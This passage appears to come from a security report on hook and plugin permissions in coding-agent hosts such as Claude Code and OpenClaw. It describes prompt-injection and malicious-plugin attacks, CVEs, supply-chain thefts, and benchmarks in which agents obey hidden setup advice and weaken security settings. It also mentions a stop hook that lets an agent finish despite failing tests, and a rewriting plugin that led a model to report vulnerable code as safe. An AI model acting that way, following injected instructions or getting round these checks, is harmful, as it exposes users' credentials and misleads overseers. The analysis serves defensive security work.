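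The event just before a tool call has the opposite problem of giving a hook too many powers at once. A hook that only needs to deny calls can also approve them, rewrite their arguments and add context, much as Firefox's interfaces gave extensions more than they needed. The limits also don't restrict what a hook can see. For every event, Claude Code gives the hook the path to a file containing the conversation, so a command hook that runs on a desktop notification can read everything the user and the model have written.

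Claude Code does reduce a hook's powers in two narrower cases. If an operator runs a command hook in the background, Claude Code ignores its decisions, though the hook can still add context for the next turn. The second case is Monitor, a tool that starts and watches shell commands. Since version 2.1.314, hooks written for the ordinary shell tool, Bash, also run on Monitor's commands, but there they can only deny the command or ask the user. A hook can approve or rewrite Monitor's commands only if it has an entry that covers Monitor, which is close to requiring a declaration of the power to approve. Nothing in the documentation suggests that Anthropic plans to extend this requirement to other tools.

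#### Approvals that outlast the hook

The operator's deny and ask rules limit a hook's "allow", and so can a tool server. If the server marks a tool as needing the user's involvement, no hook can skip the prompt.

Another event fires when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission. A hook that approves the request can also change the permission rules, either for the session or by saving the changes in the project's or the user's settings file. For example, a hook could approve one harmless formatting command and add a rule that allows every shell command. If it saved that rule in the user's settings, the rule would remain after the user deleted the hook.

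The same format can remove rules, and Anthropic's description does not limit this to allow rules. If Claude Code accepts the removal of a deny rule, a hook could remove the rule that would have blocked its next approval. A deny rule is safer in managed settings, which a hook cannot write to. A declaration that listed only "approve" would not cover these rule changes, so it needs separate entries for approving one action and for changing the rules for later actions.

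Claude Code also lets hooks add other components. A hook that runs at the start of a session can download new skills and have Claude Code load them, and a skill can include its own hooks. A company can partly guard against such changes with a hook that runs when settings or skill files are edited and can stop the edits from taking effect in the current session.

#### Rewrites and later checks

When a hook rewrites a tool's arguments, Claude Code applies the permission rules to the new version, which follows the principle of checking a request after its last change. Other hooks don't check the new version, because Claude Code runs all the hooks for an event in parallel. If a formatting hook adds an outside recipient to a message, the hook that checks recipients presumably checks the original list. A restriction on recipients is therefore more reliable as a permission rule than as a hook, if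 the rule syntax can express it.

In auto mode, Claude Code can also deny a call if a hook changes it after the classifier has reviewed it. The model may then submit the new version for review. If the hook tries to rewrite it again, Claude Code drops the rewrite, so the call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. This also prevents endless rewriting. But the denial usually isn't triggered when command hooks in settings files and plugins change shell commands or file edits, which are the calls where an unreviewed change could do the most damage.

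The classifier cannot read tool results, but a hook may attach a short note about one, such as that a query ran on a test database. The note can influence what the classifier approves, and Claude Code limits this influence according to where the hook comes from. The classifier treats a note from a hook in settings, a plugin or a skill as unverified, and checks any claim about what the user wanted against the user's own messages. It may give more weight to a note if an application that embeds Claude Code registered the hook in its own code.

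#### Hooks that fail

Unlike Kubernetes, which fails closed by default, Claude Code fails open for most events. If a policy hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, the tool call continues to the usual permission checks. Even an exit code of 1, which conventionally signals failure on Unix, does not block the call unless the hook also printed a valid refusal. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set a command or web hook to block the action when the hook fails.

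The default reflects the many uses of hooks. A broken formatting script should not stop all work, and a hook's entry in Claude Code does not show whether it is a formatter or a guard. If hooks declared their powers, the host could apply a suitable default to each, failing closed for any hook that declared the power to deny.

#### Who may supply hooks

Companies can control where Claude Code's hooks come from. The `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins the company has forced on. A less strict setting allows hooks from plugins as well as managed ones. Users cannot turn off managed hooks from their own settings.

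These controls suit a company that wants to run only a few trusted guards. They restrict who may supply a hook but not what it may do, so each managed hook can still do everything its event allows, and it keeps the user's access to files. Individual users get a coarser choice. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user confirms that the folder is trusted, and that one answer covers all the hooks. In non-interactive runs, it treats the folder as trusted without asking.

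In Claude Code, web hooks come closest to declaring which resources they use. A web hook sends the event to a server instead of running a command, and its entry lists the environment variables that may go into its request headers. Claude Code leaves any other variable blank. Administrators can add company-wide lists of permitted addresses and variables. Because the hook's code runs on another machine, it cannot directly read the user's files or keys, as a command hook can. The server still receives everything in the event, which may include confidential text.

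Plugins can also contain what Anthropic calls mods, which register JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls in its own process. Mods can respond to events and draw in the interface. They are in much the same position as LangChain's middleware.

### The eight powers compared

In the table below, "declared" means the component's author must list the power, and "fixed" means the interface accepts only certain answers. "Unlimited" means the framework's hook interface neither requires the author to list the power nor restricts the answers. The entries describe installed components that use the official interface. OpenClaw's bundled plugins are exempt from some of the limits.

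| Power | LangChain | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Observe | Unlimited | Declared as "read" for eleven hooks; some message hooks have no gate | Unlimited, since every hook gets the path to the conversation |
| Add context | Unlimited | Covered by "read", unless the operator closes the prompt gate | Fixed by event |
| Rewrite | Unlimited | Declared for tool results; operator's switch for the final request; unlimited for outgoing messages | Fixed: tool arguments and results, but not the user's prompt |
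| Deny | Unlimited | Fixed: block a run or a tool call | Fixed by event |
| Approve | Unlimited | Fixed for ordinary tool hooks, which block or ask; trusted policies declare only a name | Fixed: deny rules still apply, but a hook can add lasting allow rules |
| Redirect | Declared for jumps before and after the model call | Covered by "read"; the built-in runner allows at most three revisions | Fixed by event |
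| Route | Unlimited | Covered by "read", within the operator's limits on models | Fixed: block a requested switch, but not choose the new model |
| Extend | Unlimited | Declared for tools, trusted policies and tool-result middleware | Unlimited: a hook can install skills that carry more hooks |

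## Reported failures and what a declaration would have changed

None of these frameworks makes components declare everything they can do, so the judgments below about whether a declaration would have stopped a failure assume a stricter host. This host blocks any power or access, including access to files and the network, that a component has not both declared and been granted.

### Settings that arrive with a project

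Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside each project, so that a team can share them. Anyone who can change the project's code can also change that file. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), working for the security company Check Point, report three flaws in this arrangement in *Caught in the Hook*. Anthropic fixed all three before the report came out.

The first flaw concerned hooks. The researchers gave a test project a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code, it asked whether they trusted the folder and said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They accepted and expected a second prompt before the hook ran, because Claude Code asks before it runs the model's shell commands, but the calculator opened immediately. A hostile hook could have run any command the user had permission to run.

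Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, but the hook still gets the same access once the user accepts. Showing users the hook's declaration would probably have helped only a little, since few people read Android's permission lists. A restrictive default would do more. Common jobs for a project hook, such as formatting code, don't need the network or files outside the project, so a host could withhold both unless an administrator grants them. That would have stopped a hostile hook from reading the developer's cloud keys, though it could still have planted code in the project for the developer to run later.

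A project can also name tool servers, which Claude Code starts by running a command. The new warning covered those commands. But Claude Code had settings that approved such servers in advance, and the project's own file could contain those settings. When the researchers tried this, the command ran before they could read the warning. Anthropic published this flaw under the public identifier CVE-2025-59536.

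The project's files had in effect both requested permission and granted it. Under a rule in Joshi's catalogue that prohibits this, an extension gets no grants until the user has trusted it. A host that accepted grants only from the user or an administrator would have prevented the flaw.

The third flaw, which needed no hook or command, was that a project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. When the researchers set this address to their own server, requests arrived before they had answered the trust prompt, and each contained their full API key, the secret that identifies the account to bill. The key also gave access to files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace. The service blocked downloads of user-uploaded files, but the researchers found a way around that.

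In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings file could choose the address for requests, and the user supplied the key. The program combined authority from these two sources, as the compiler did in Hardy's story. Anthropic's fix delays every request until the user accepts the folder. This protects users who have not yet decided, but an accepted project can apparently still choose the address.

If project files had to declare that they need permission to route requests, the host could refuse that permission to all of them. A company that uses its own gateway could set the address centrally instead. The host could also send each key only to its provider's address.

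### What a user agrees to

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a project can run code after one click on the trust prompt in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In an automated run, the attack needs no click. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to the full project configuration.

This position has some merit, because a developer who trusts a project will probably build and run its code soon anyway, and limits on its hooks would not restrict that code. But people also open projects to find out what is in them. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that can run after the trust prompt but before the user has typed anything. Its examples of projects people might open include a take-home interview, an open-source project that needs debugging and a sample application from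 a new vendor. A job applicant has good reason to let an agent read the interview project, and almost none to let the project's hooks use their cloud keys. The applicant could make that distinction with a list of powers, but not with a single "yes".

Attackers have already used project settings in this way. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a change an attacker made in June 2026 to mantine-datatable and four related projects. The attacker labelled it a routine dependency update, but it added no dependencies. It planted a 4.3 MB file that launched the worm and set up five tools to start it: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the project's test script. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven configuration files that the worm used. Enforced declarations in the coding agents would have limited what the worm could do when one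 of them started it, but it would still have run with the developer's full access when the developer ran the project's tests.

Tenable describes malware that looks for installed coding agents by name and adds a hook to each one it finds, so that the malware runs again whenever the developer starts a session. Adding a hook uses the power to extend. But the malware already runs as the user, so it could edit a grant stored in the user's files as easily as it edits the list of hooks. Declarations would help only if the host kept grants somewhere the user's ordinary programs can't write to, such as centrally managed settings.

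The host also has to attach a grant to the right project. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code used a file inside the repository to decide whether the user had already trusted a folder, but did not validate the file's contents. A hostile repository could pass for a trusted one and run its hooks immediately if the attacker knew or guessed the path of a folder the user had trusted. With declarations, the hostile project would have received the permissions the user had granted the trusted one. Those might be much narrower than full access, but the user would still not have seen a prompt.

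### A pinned plugin with different code inside

A marketplace can guard against malicious updates by reviewing one exact version of a plugin and pinning it, so that agents install only that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked what they had installed. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request lead to different code without the victim clicking anything, and the installation would look normal.

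An attacker first needs control of the repository, but that may not be hard to get. In earlier work, AIR counted 925 hijacked skills, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it gains when public ones look unsafe. There is little doubt about the flaw itself, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their programs.

Constantin (2026), in a news article also titled *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that compares the installed files with the pin and stops if they differ. By 21 September Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

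A declaration could have limited what the substitute code was able to do, though it would not have prevented the swap. AIR points out that plugins inherit all the permissions of the employee who runs the agent, so the substitute code got them too. If the host had kept its own record of what the user granted, the new code would have had only the old plugin's permissions. But the manifest sits in the plugin's repository, so the attacker could replace it along with the code, and a host that simply applied the new manifest would have given no protection.

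A user installing a plugin for the first time has no earlier grant to compare with its request. The marketplace could record the declaration it reviewed next to the pin, and the host could refuse a plugin whose manifest asked for more. Even so, a swapped plugin would be as dangerous as before if it already had permission to run shell commands. The hijacked Cyberhaven extension likewise already had the permissions it needed.

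### Commands that the host itself started

When a coding agent starts, it usually runs Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, to find out which files have changed. Some Git settings name a command for Git to run, and a project can choose that command. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold Security found eight flaws, across seven agents, that let a project run its own command this way. The command ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent it ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in.

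These flaws are harder to exploit because an ordinary download through Git does not copy the dangerous settings. The project has to arrive as a set of files, for instance in an archive or a shared folder. A week after the news broke, Heaton (2026) wrote in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that no source had reported anyone exploiting the flaws.

Declarations for components would have made no difference to the failure described in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), because no hook, filter or router was involved. Francisco Rosales of Manifold, whom the piece quotes, explains that the agent's own code starts Git, so the "permission model never sees it."

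Least privilege would have helped if the host had applied it to its own helper programs. Listing the changed files in a project requires reading the project and little else. If the host had started Git without access to the network or the user's other files, the attacker's command would have run under the same limits.

The history of fixes also supports setting a general limit rather than fixing one case at a time. VS Code fixed the same vulnerability in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusts the project. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but The Hacker News reports that Manifold found the old behaviour again in a June 2026 version. Anthropic fixed it again, but a second route, through a command for reviewing code in the cloud, still worked on 1 September 2026.

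According to paddo, the later fixes remove dangerous settings at each place where the program calls Git, so the developers of every new feature have to remember to do the same. They also need a complete list of those settings. OpenAI published three flaws in Codex on one day, each involving a different setting. The Linux verifier's list of prohibited address types failed in a similar way when a new type appeared. paddo tested the first route in a newer version of Claude Code and found it closed.

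### A router that stole credentials

LiteLLM is a library that routes requests to many model providers through one interface. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites 95 million downloads in a month. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other machines and secrets in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

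LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline from the security company Integrity360, in which researchers at FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48, after those 40 minutes had passed. They noticed it because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until their machine crashed. FutureSearch was the first to report the compromise to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the mistake, the malicious versions might have stayed up much longer.

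Unlike the email company's router, LiteLLM calls the model itself, so it needs the model providers' keys and network access to those providers. It doesn't need login keys to other machines. A declaration that limited its network access to known providers, enforced from outside the process, would have blocked the upload to the lookalike address. The thieves would then have had to get the data out through a permitted provider.

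A check inside the agent's own program would not have been enough. The second malicious version included a type of file that Python can execute whenever it starts, so the code could run before any host had loaded its rules, and even in a program that never used the router.

The attackers probably got in through another over-privileged program. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that checked their code before each release. All the steps in LiteLLM's build system shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to a reviewed version, so a compromised copy ran and could read those credentials.

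A scanner needs to read code and report what it finds, so it does not need a publishing password. If the build system had enforced a declaration limiting the scanner to that access, the attackers would probably not have obtained the credentials from it. Like many hooks, the scanner was meant to make the system safer but had more access than it needed. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments and to replace the stored passwords with short-lived credentials. The first principle in their plan is to limit what each package can access.

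LiteLLM customers who used its official packaged image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions. Plugin4Shell shows that such a pin works only if the installing program checks it.

### Guards that fail silently

Many hook failures involve no attacker. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes a hook meant to stop the agent from uploading code. The hook returned a refusal, but it was malformed, so Cursor ran the command anyway. The user worked around this by building the refusal with a proper formatting tool instead of pasting the command into it, which suggests that unusual characters in a command could break the refusal of that command. Someone who replied and passed the report to Cursor's developers agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

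If the hook had declared the power to deny, Cursor could have treated its unreadable answer as a refusal.

A hook may also fail to run. Theory Delta's *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* (2026) draws on users' issue reports and lists more than 25 ways hooks had failed by March 2026. In one, a hook sometimes did not start, the tool call went ahead, and Claude Code recorded no error. Anthropic may have fixed some of these failures since.

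Limiting a component's permissions does not help when a guard hook never starts. But a declaration could also mark the hook as required before certain tools run, and the host could refuse to run those tools without the hook's response. That check belongs in the code that runs the tools, because if it were in the code that starts the hooks, one bug could disable both the hook and the check.

### Hooks that never let the agent finish

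A stop hook runs when an agent is about to end its turn and can send it back to work, for example because a test has failed. If the hook is faulty, the agent may never be able to satisfy it. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes the resulting cycle, in which the agent tries to finish, the hook blocks it and returns a reason, and the agent tries again.

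The usual precaution against endless loops makes a stop hook less effective. *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You* offers a script that runs a project's tests when Claude tries to stop and sends it back to work if they fail. If a stop hook has already sent Claude back once, the script skips the tests, so Claude can finish with the same failures. At one stage, what appears to be OpenAI's code for Codex did something similar. *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* includes a warning message that the program is ignoring a stop hook's second block to avoid an infinite loop.

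In these cases, nothing limits how many times a hook can redirect the agent. A hook could declare a maximum, and a host that enforced it would end the loop, much as OpenClaw's runner does after three revisions. Someone still has to decide what happens when the limit is reached. Joshi requires every turn to end with exactly one recorded reason, and requires an on-screen explanation for any ending other than a normal finish. The user would then know that the agent had run out of attempts and that the tests had not passed.

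### A guard on the wrong tool

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes asking a coding agent called Bob Shell to change one part of a small web application and leave the configuration alone. To enforce this, Eisele attached a hook to the tool that writes files. The agent made its changes with a separate tool for applying patches, so the hook never ran. The changes were all in permitted folders, and Eisele found the gap only by reading the list of tool calls.

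Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit it should have allowed. The hook could not find the edit's details because they were not where the documentation placed them. Eisele noticed straight away because the hook blocked anything it could not read. A hook that failed open would have approved every edit and seemed to work.

Eisele's hook still did not cover shell commands, which can also change files. An example in Anthropic's guide to hooks has the same gap. It protects sensitive files by running a check only before Claude Code's Edit and Write tools.

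Eisele's hook had the permissions it needed but was attached to too few tools, so a list of permissions would not have helped. Declaring which files to protect might have helped, because the host could then work out which tools can change them, much as Kubernetes can forward equivalent requests made through other API versions to a webhook. The host can't reliably predict which files a shell command will change, so for those commands the operator would need a sandbox that blocks the write itself.

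### A declaration that caused the fault

Spring AI Alibaba, a Java framework for building agents, requires hooks to declare where they may jump, as LangChain does. The user wangliuliu1115 wrote a hook that looks for a saved answer before the agent calls the model. If the hook finds one, it ends the run; otherwise it returns normally, and the agent should continue.

In issue 4421, *MessagesModelHook 跳转控制逻辑异常* (roughly, "faulty jump control"), the user reports that the run always ended at this hook, whether or not it had asked to jump, so later hooks never ran. According to wangliuliu1115, this happened because the hook's declaration listed the end of the run as a possible destination, which made the framework go there every time. The framework's documentation shows the same pattern and says the run should continue.

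LangChain ignores undeclared jumps. Spring AI Alibaba seems to have had the reverse problem, treating permission to jump as an instruction to jump, though the evidence is one user's report covering two versions. In both, a mistake in handling the declaration changed what the agent did without raising an error. Developers who add declarations to a host should therefore test that a declared permission has no effect until the component uses it.

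### Lost edits and lost instructions

The evidence for two other faults comes from how hosts work, not from incident reports. The first can happen when two components rewrite the same thing in parallel, as hooks can in Anthropic's Claude Code. Suppose one of the email company's hooks removes a card number from an outgoing message and another adds a signature. Each starts from the original text and returns a complete new version. If the host keeps the version that arrives last, the customer gets a message that either lacks the signature or still contains the card number, and the result can vary between messages.

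If both hooks had declared that they rewrite the message text, the host could have detected the conflict when it loaded them, and either rejected the second or run them one after the other. A declaration that listed only "rewrite", without naming the field, would produce many false alarms, because two hooks that edit different fields don't conflict.

A declaration of "rewrite" would still allow the second fault, in which the summariser drops the rule about refunds. The evidence for Joshi's remedy, restoring the standing rules after each summary, is thin. Joshi tested it in one program, with scripted replies in place of a real model, and did not test it in a later assessment of the same program.

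### The verdicts

These cases can't show how often components fail or what share of failures declarations would prevent. Security companies publish much of the material on attacks, and they have reason to pick the most alarming results. Users report a faulty hook only if they notice it, and a guard that never ran may leave no trace. Hardly anyone writes about the many sessions in which every hook worked. The verdicts are also judgements about a host that nobody has built, so they indicate which kinds of failure a declaration could address, but not how well it would work in practice.

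| Case | Power or access involved | Effect of an enforced declaration |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code project hooks | Any command, with the user's full access | Less harm, if the host denies network and outside files by default |
| Pre-approved tool servers (CVE-2025-59536) | A project could approve its own request | Prevented, if only users and administrators can grant |
| Redirected model address (CVE-2026-21852) | Route, using the user's key | Prevented, if project files cannot route |
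| Falsely trusted folder (CVE-2026-40068) | Another project's grant | Less harm, if that grant was narrow |
| Miasma worm | Start-up commands in several tools | Less harm inside the agents, none prevented elsewhere |
| Malware that adds its own hook | Extend | No difference, unless the malware cannot edit grants |
| Plugin4Shell | The user's full access | Less harm, if the host keeps its own record of grants |
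| Git-configuration flaws | The host's own helper program | No difference |
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | Files, credentials and network | Less harm, if enforced from outside the process |
| Scanner in LiteLLM's build system | Publishing credentials | Probably prevented |
| Malformed refusal in Cursor | Deny, with the host failing open | Prevented, if the host fails closed for declared guards |
| Hook that does not start | Deny, never used | Prevented, if the host requires the guard's answer |
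| Endless stop hook | Redirect, without limit | Prevented, if the declaration caps the repeats |
| Guard on the wrong editing tool | Deny, on too few tools | No difference, unless it lists files instead of tools |
| Spring AI Alibaba jump | Redirect | The declaration caused the fault |
| Two conflicting rewriters | Rewrite, on the same text | Prevented, if the declaration names the fields |
| Summariser that loses a rule | Rewrite | No difference |

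## Controlled experiments on hooks and scaffolding

Controlled experiments, unlike incident reports, can show how often an attack works and how much a limit helps, because researchers run the same attack many times and change one setting. Researchers have measured what a hostile hook can do and how well limits on tools work, but apparently haven't tested what happens when a host holds each component to the control-flow powers it declares.

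### A trusted plugin that adds a hook

In September 2026 Li and colleagues tested attacks in which a plugin becomes malicious after installation. Their attack program, HookPry, starts with a harmless plugin and then issues an update that adds a hook under the same name. The attacker controls only the plugin's description and hook settings, and needs neither a software bug nor hidden instructions to the model. In Claude Code, an update loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval.

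The researchers wrote 40 attack cases and ran each in 25 combinations of seven agent products and five models, making 1,000 runs. They used fake files and credentials. A run counted as a success only if checks outside the agent confirmed every intended effect; starting the hook was not enough. Of the 1,000 runs, 770 (77.0%) succeeded and another 34 partly succeeded. No product explicitly blocked an attack.

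Claude Code had the lowest success rate, at 52.5%, followed by Codex CLI at 65.0%, OpenHarness at 71.7% and OpenClaw at 81.9%. OpenCode, WorkBuddy and Hermes all exceeded 90%, with Hermes the highest at 92.5%. The choice of model made almost no difference in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw, because the host runs a hook without involving the model. It mattered more in some other products, where the hook ran only when the model used a particular tool.

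Every run began with the plugin installed and the update delivered. The 77.0% is therefore the attack's success rate once it has reached a victim, and real attacks would fail more often.

#### What the 0% result means

Li and colleagues also considered a host in which new hooks cannot inherit the approval a user gave the plugin earlier. They used 50 targets in Claude Code with a single model. The full attack succeeded on 46 of them (92%), and they give the success rate under the stricter rule as 0%.

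The paper derived this figure from the structure of the attack, not by attacking a host that had the rule. The attack needs the new hook to load, so if the host refuses to load it, none of the later steps can happen. The paper labels the result "structural" and leaves tests of update approval and least-privilege hooks to future work.

A real host would have to decide what to do with the new hook. If it asked users for approval, the attack's success rate would depend on how many said yes, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An attacker could also leave the hook's entry alone and change the script it runs, as the Cyberhaven attacker did by replacing an extension's code. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tying a signed manifest to the code as well as approving changed hooks one by one. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time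 Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) goes further by checking that nothing a skill depends on has changed since someone granted the permission.

Still, the result shows a weakness in these hosts, which tie approval to a plugin's name. A host with declarations could tie approval to the declared permissions instead and, like Chrome, prompt users again only when an update requires more. Users would see fewer prompts than if they had to approve every new hook, but a hostile update that stayed within the approved permissions would still load.

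#### Scanning for malicious hooks

Li and colleagues also tested three static scanners, which examine files without running them, on 40 malicious and 40 harmless plugins. Microsoft Defender detected none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code scanner, found 19 using five general rules, and a set of eight rules the researchers wrote for hooks found 20. Together the three scanners found 21 and missed the other 19 (47.5%). They raised no false alarms, but the harmless plugins were simple ones the researchers had made themselves.

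Rules written for hooks caught only one more plugin than general rules did. Scanners have to recognise malicious code, which attackers can disguise, but a host can block a hook's network access without determining whether the hook is malicious.

### Which limits would stop which attacks

HookPry has ten attack objectives. The success rates below are averages across the seven products, and the last two columns are a judgement about which limits would apply.

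| Objective | Success | Kind of limit | What the host would withhold |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| Alter a tool's output | 71.4% | Control flow | Power to rewrite results |
| Weaken the host's settings | 93.5% | Both | Power to extend or approve; write access to settings |
| Survive in the host's settings | 55.3% | Both | Power to extend; write access to settings |
| Steal credentials | 85.0% | Resource | Keys, network |
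| Steal other data | 86.3% | Resource | Files, network |
| Hijack computing power | 93.4% | Resource | Processor time, network |
| Take commands from outside | 41.7% | Resource | Network |
| Tamper with source code | 80.4% | Resource | Write access to code |
| Hide traces from the developer | 70.9% | Resource | Write access to files |
| Spread to neighbouring projects | 81.6% | Resource | Write access outside the project |

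Limits on resource access would be enough to prevent seven of the ten objectives. Only the first objective depends on a control-flow power alone. In one example, a plugin called `output-enricher` changed the result of a security check to show no vulnerabilities, and the model told the user that the code was safe. Preventing this would have required withholding the power to rewrite, not just access to files and the network. But a plugin that advertises richer output could plausibly have declared that power.

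The count depends on how the researchers chose their objectives, although it looks like a strong argument for sandboxes and a weak one for control-flow declarations. They started with what a shell command can do and matched it to known types of cyberattack. Their list does not include approving a refund that should wait for a manager, sending a request to a different model or blocking a legitimate action.

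Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much harm a hook can do without touching the machine directly. They turned each of 50 malicious tool descriptions into a hook that only added the text to the model's context, so harm occurred only if the model followed the text and called a tool. Of these hooks, 28 succeeded (56%), compared with 46 of 50 hooks that acted directly. Twelve of the text-only hooks never started, so about three-quarters of those that did start succeeded. The test supplied a tool that could cause the harm, and an agent without one would be safer. But for an agent with powerful tools, sandboxing its hooks would leave much of the risk in place.

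### Protections switched on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured protections that coding agents already have. The study surveyed 40 products for ten kinds of security mechanism and confirmed 205 implementations, 109 of which were off by default. It then tested nine mechanisms in six products, using one model, 23 coding tasks and 2,500 runs. Each task came with misleading material, such as maintenance notes that presented deleting a job queue as a necessary step. Automatic checks separately recorded how much of the legitimate task the agent completed and which harmful effects occurred.

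The table shows the percentage of checks passed, pooled over the products where the researchers could test both settings. "Approval review" means a second model judged permission requests; without it, the agent approved everything automatically.

| Protection | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task success, off | Task success, on |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Approval review | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
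| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on outside tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
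| Filter for injected instructions (one product) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each protection was tested with its own tasks and attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank the protections. For instance, the list of blocked commands has better figures than the list of allowed ones, but the two were tested against different attacks.

How much a restriction disrupted legitimate work depended on whether that work needed the same access as the attack. One network task required the agent to install a software package, but the installation also sent data to the attacker, so isolation stopped both. Of the 162 checks lost under network isolation, 161 depended on steps that needed the network. The list of blocked commands raised task success partly because it kept a secret signing key out of reports that would otherwise have failed their checks. The 20-point loss for untrusted projects came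 entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start. The other four products still completed every task, and attack success against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

Averages also hide differences between products. Limits on file paths cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Codex CLI, but the rate stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. Both products have a setting that fits the same description, so a manifest line such as "may write only inside the project" would mean little without a test of the host that enforces it.

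Qwen Code's list of allowed commands had the same kind of gap as Markus Eisele's hook. The list blocked a harmful checking script, but the agent then ran the same script through Python, which was allowed.

### The same model in different scaffolding

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) varied the model and the scaffolding but did not switch any protection on or off. Each of the 128 cases combines an ordinary request with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a setup guide or an extension's description. The study tested 14 pairings of six models with the scaffolds OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, and ran every case three times. Another model judged the outcomes and, in a sample, agreed with rule-based checks on about 90% of attack results.

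Attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the pairing of model and scaffolding. With GLM-5.2, the rate was 54.7% in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot, while the agent completed between 92.9% and 96.8% of the ordinary tasks. Changing the scaffolding therefore changed the attack success rate about fourfold, with little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. Because the three programs differ in many ways, we can't tell from this experiment which part of the scaffolding was responsible.

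Configuration was the weakest of the six stages of operation in all three programs. In the configuration cases, the agent followed untrusted setup advice and, for example, weakened a security setting while doing a job the user had authorised. Two of HookPry's objectives also target the host's settings, so there is a good case for keeping those settings out of reach of both the model and the components.

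Recognising an attack often did not stop it. With the model MiniMax M3, OpenClaw's agent pointed out a specific risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks succeeded.

### Least privilege for tools

Experiments that limit an agent's tools are the best indirect evidence on whether least privilege can block attacks while still letting agents do their work. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) had a group of agents repair small Python programs. One coordinated the repair, another ran the tests, a third edited the code, and a fourth checked the result. The researchers placed hostile instructions in five kinds of text, including project documentation and test output, and compared four sets of permissions over 300 runs.

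| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of permissions for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| A separate list for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed prohibitions had almost no effect because the attacks relied on ordinary-looking actions that were not on the list. A shared permission list had to allow source code edits for the agent that needed them, so the agent that ran the tests could also edit the code if hostile test output contained instructions to do so. Separate lists removed that permission from the test-running agent, which did not need it. By analogy, a plugin with a logger and an approver needs a separate grant for each, since a single grant would give the logger the power to approve.

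Separate lists more than doubled the mean time, partly because agents often repeated calls that the host had blocked. Of the seven repairs that failed, two lacked a permission they needed. The experiment used only five small programs and one model, so it can't show how often that would happen in larger projects.

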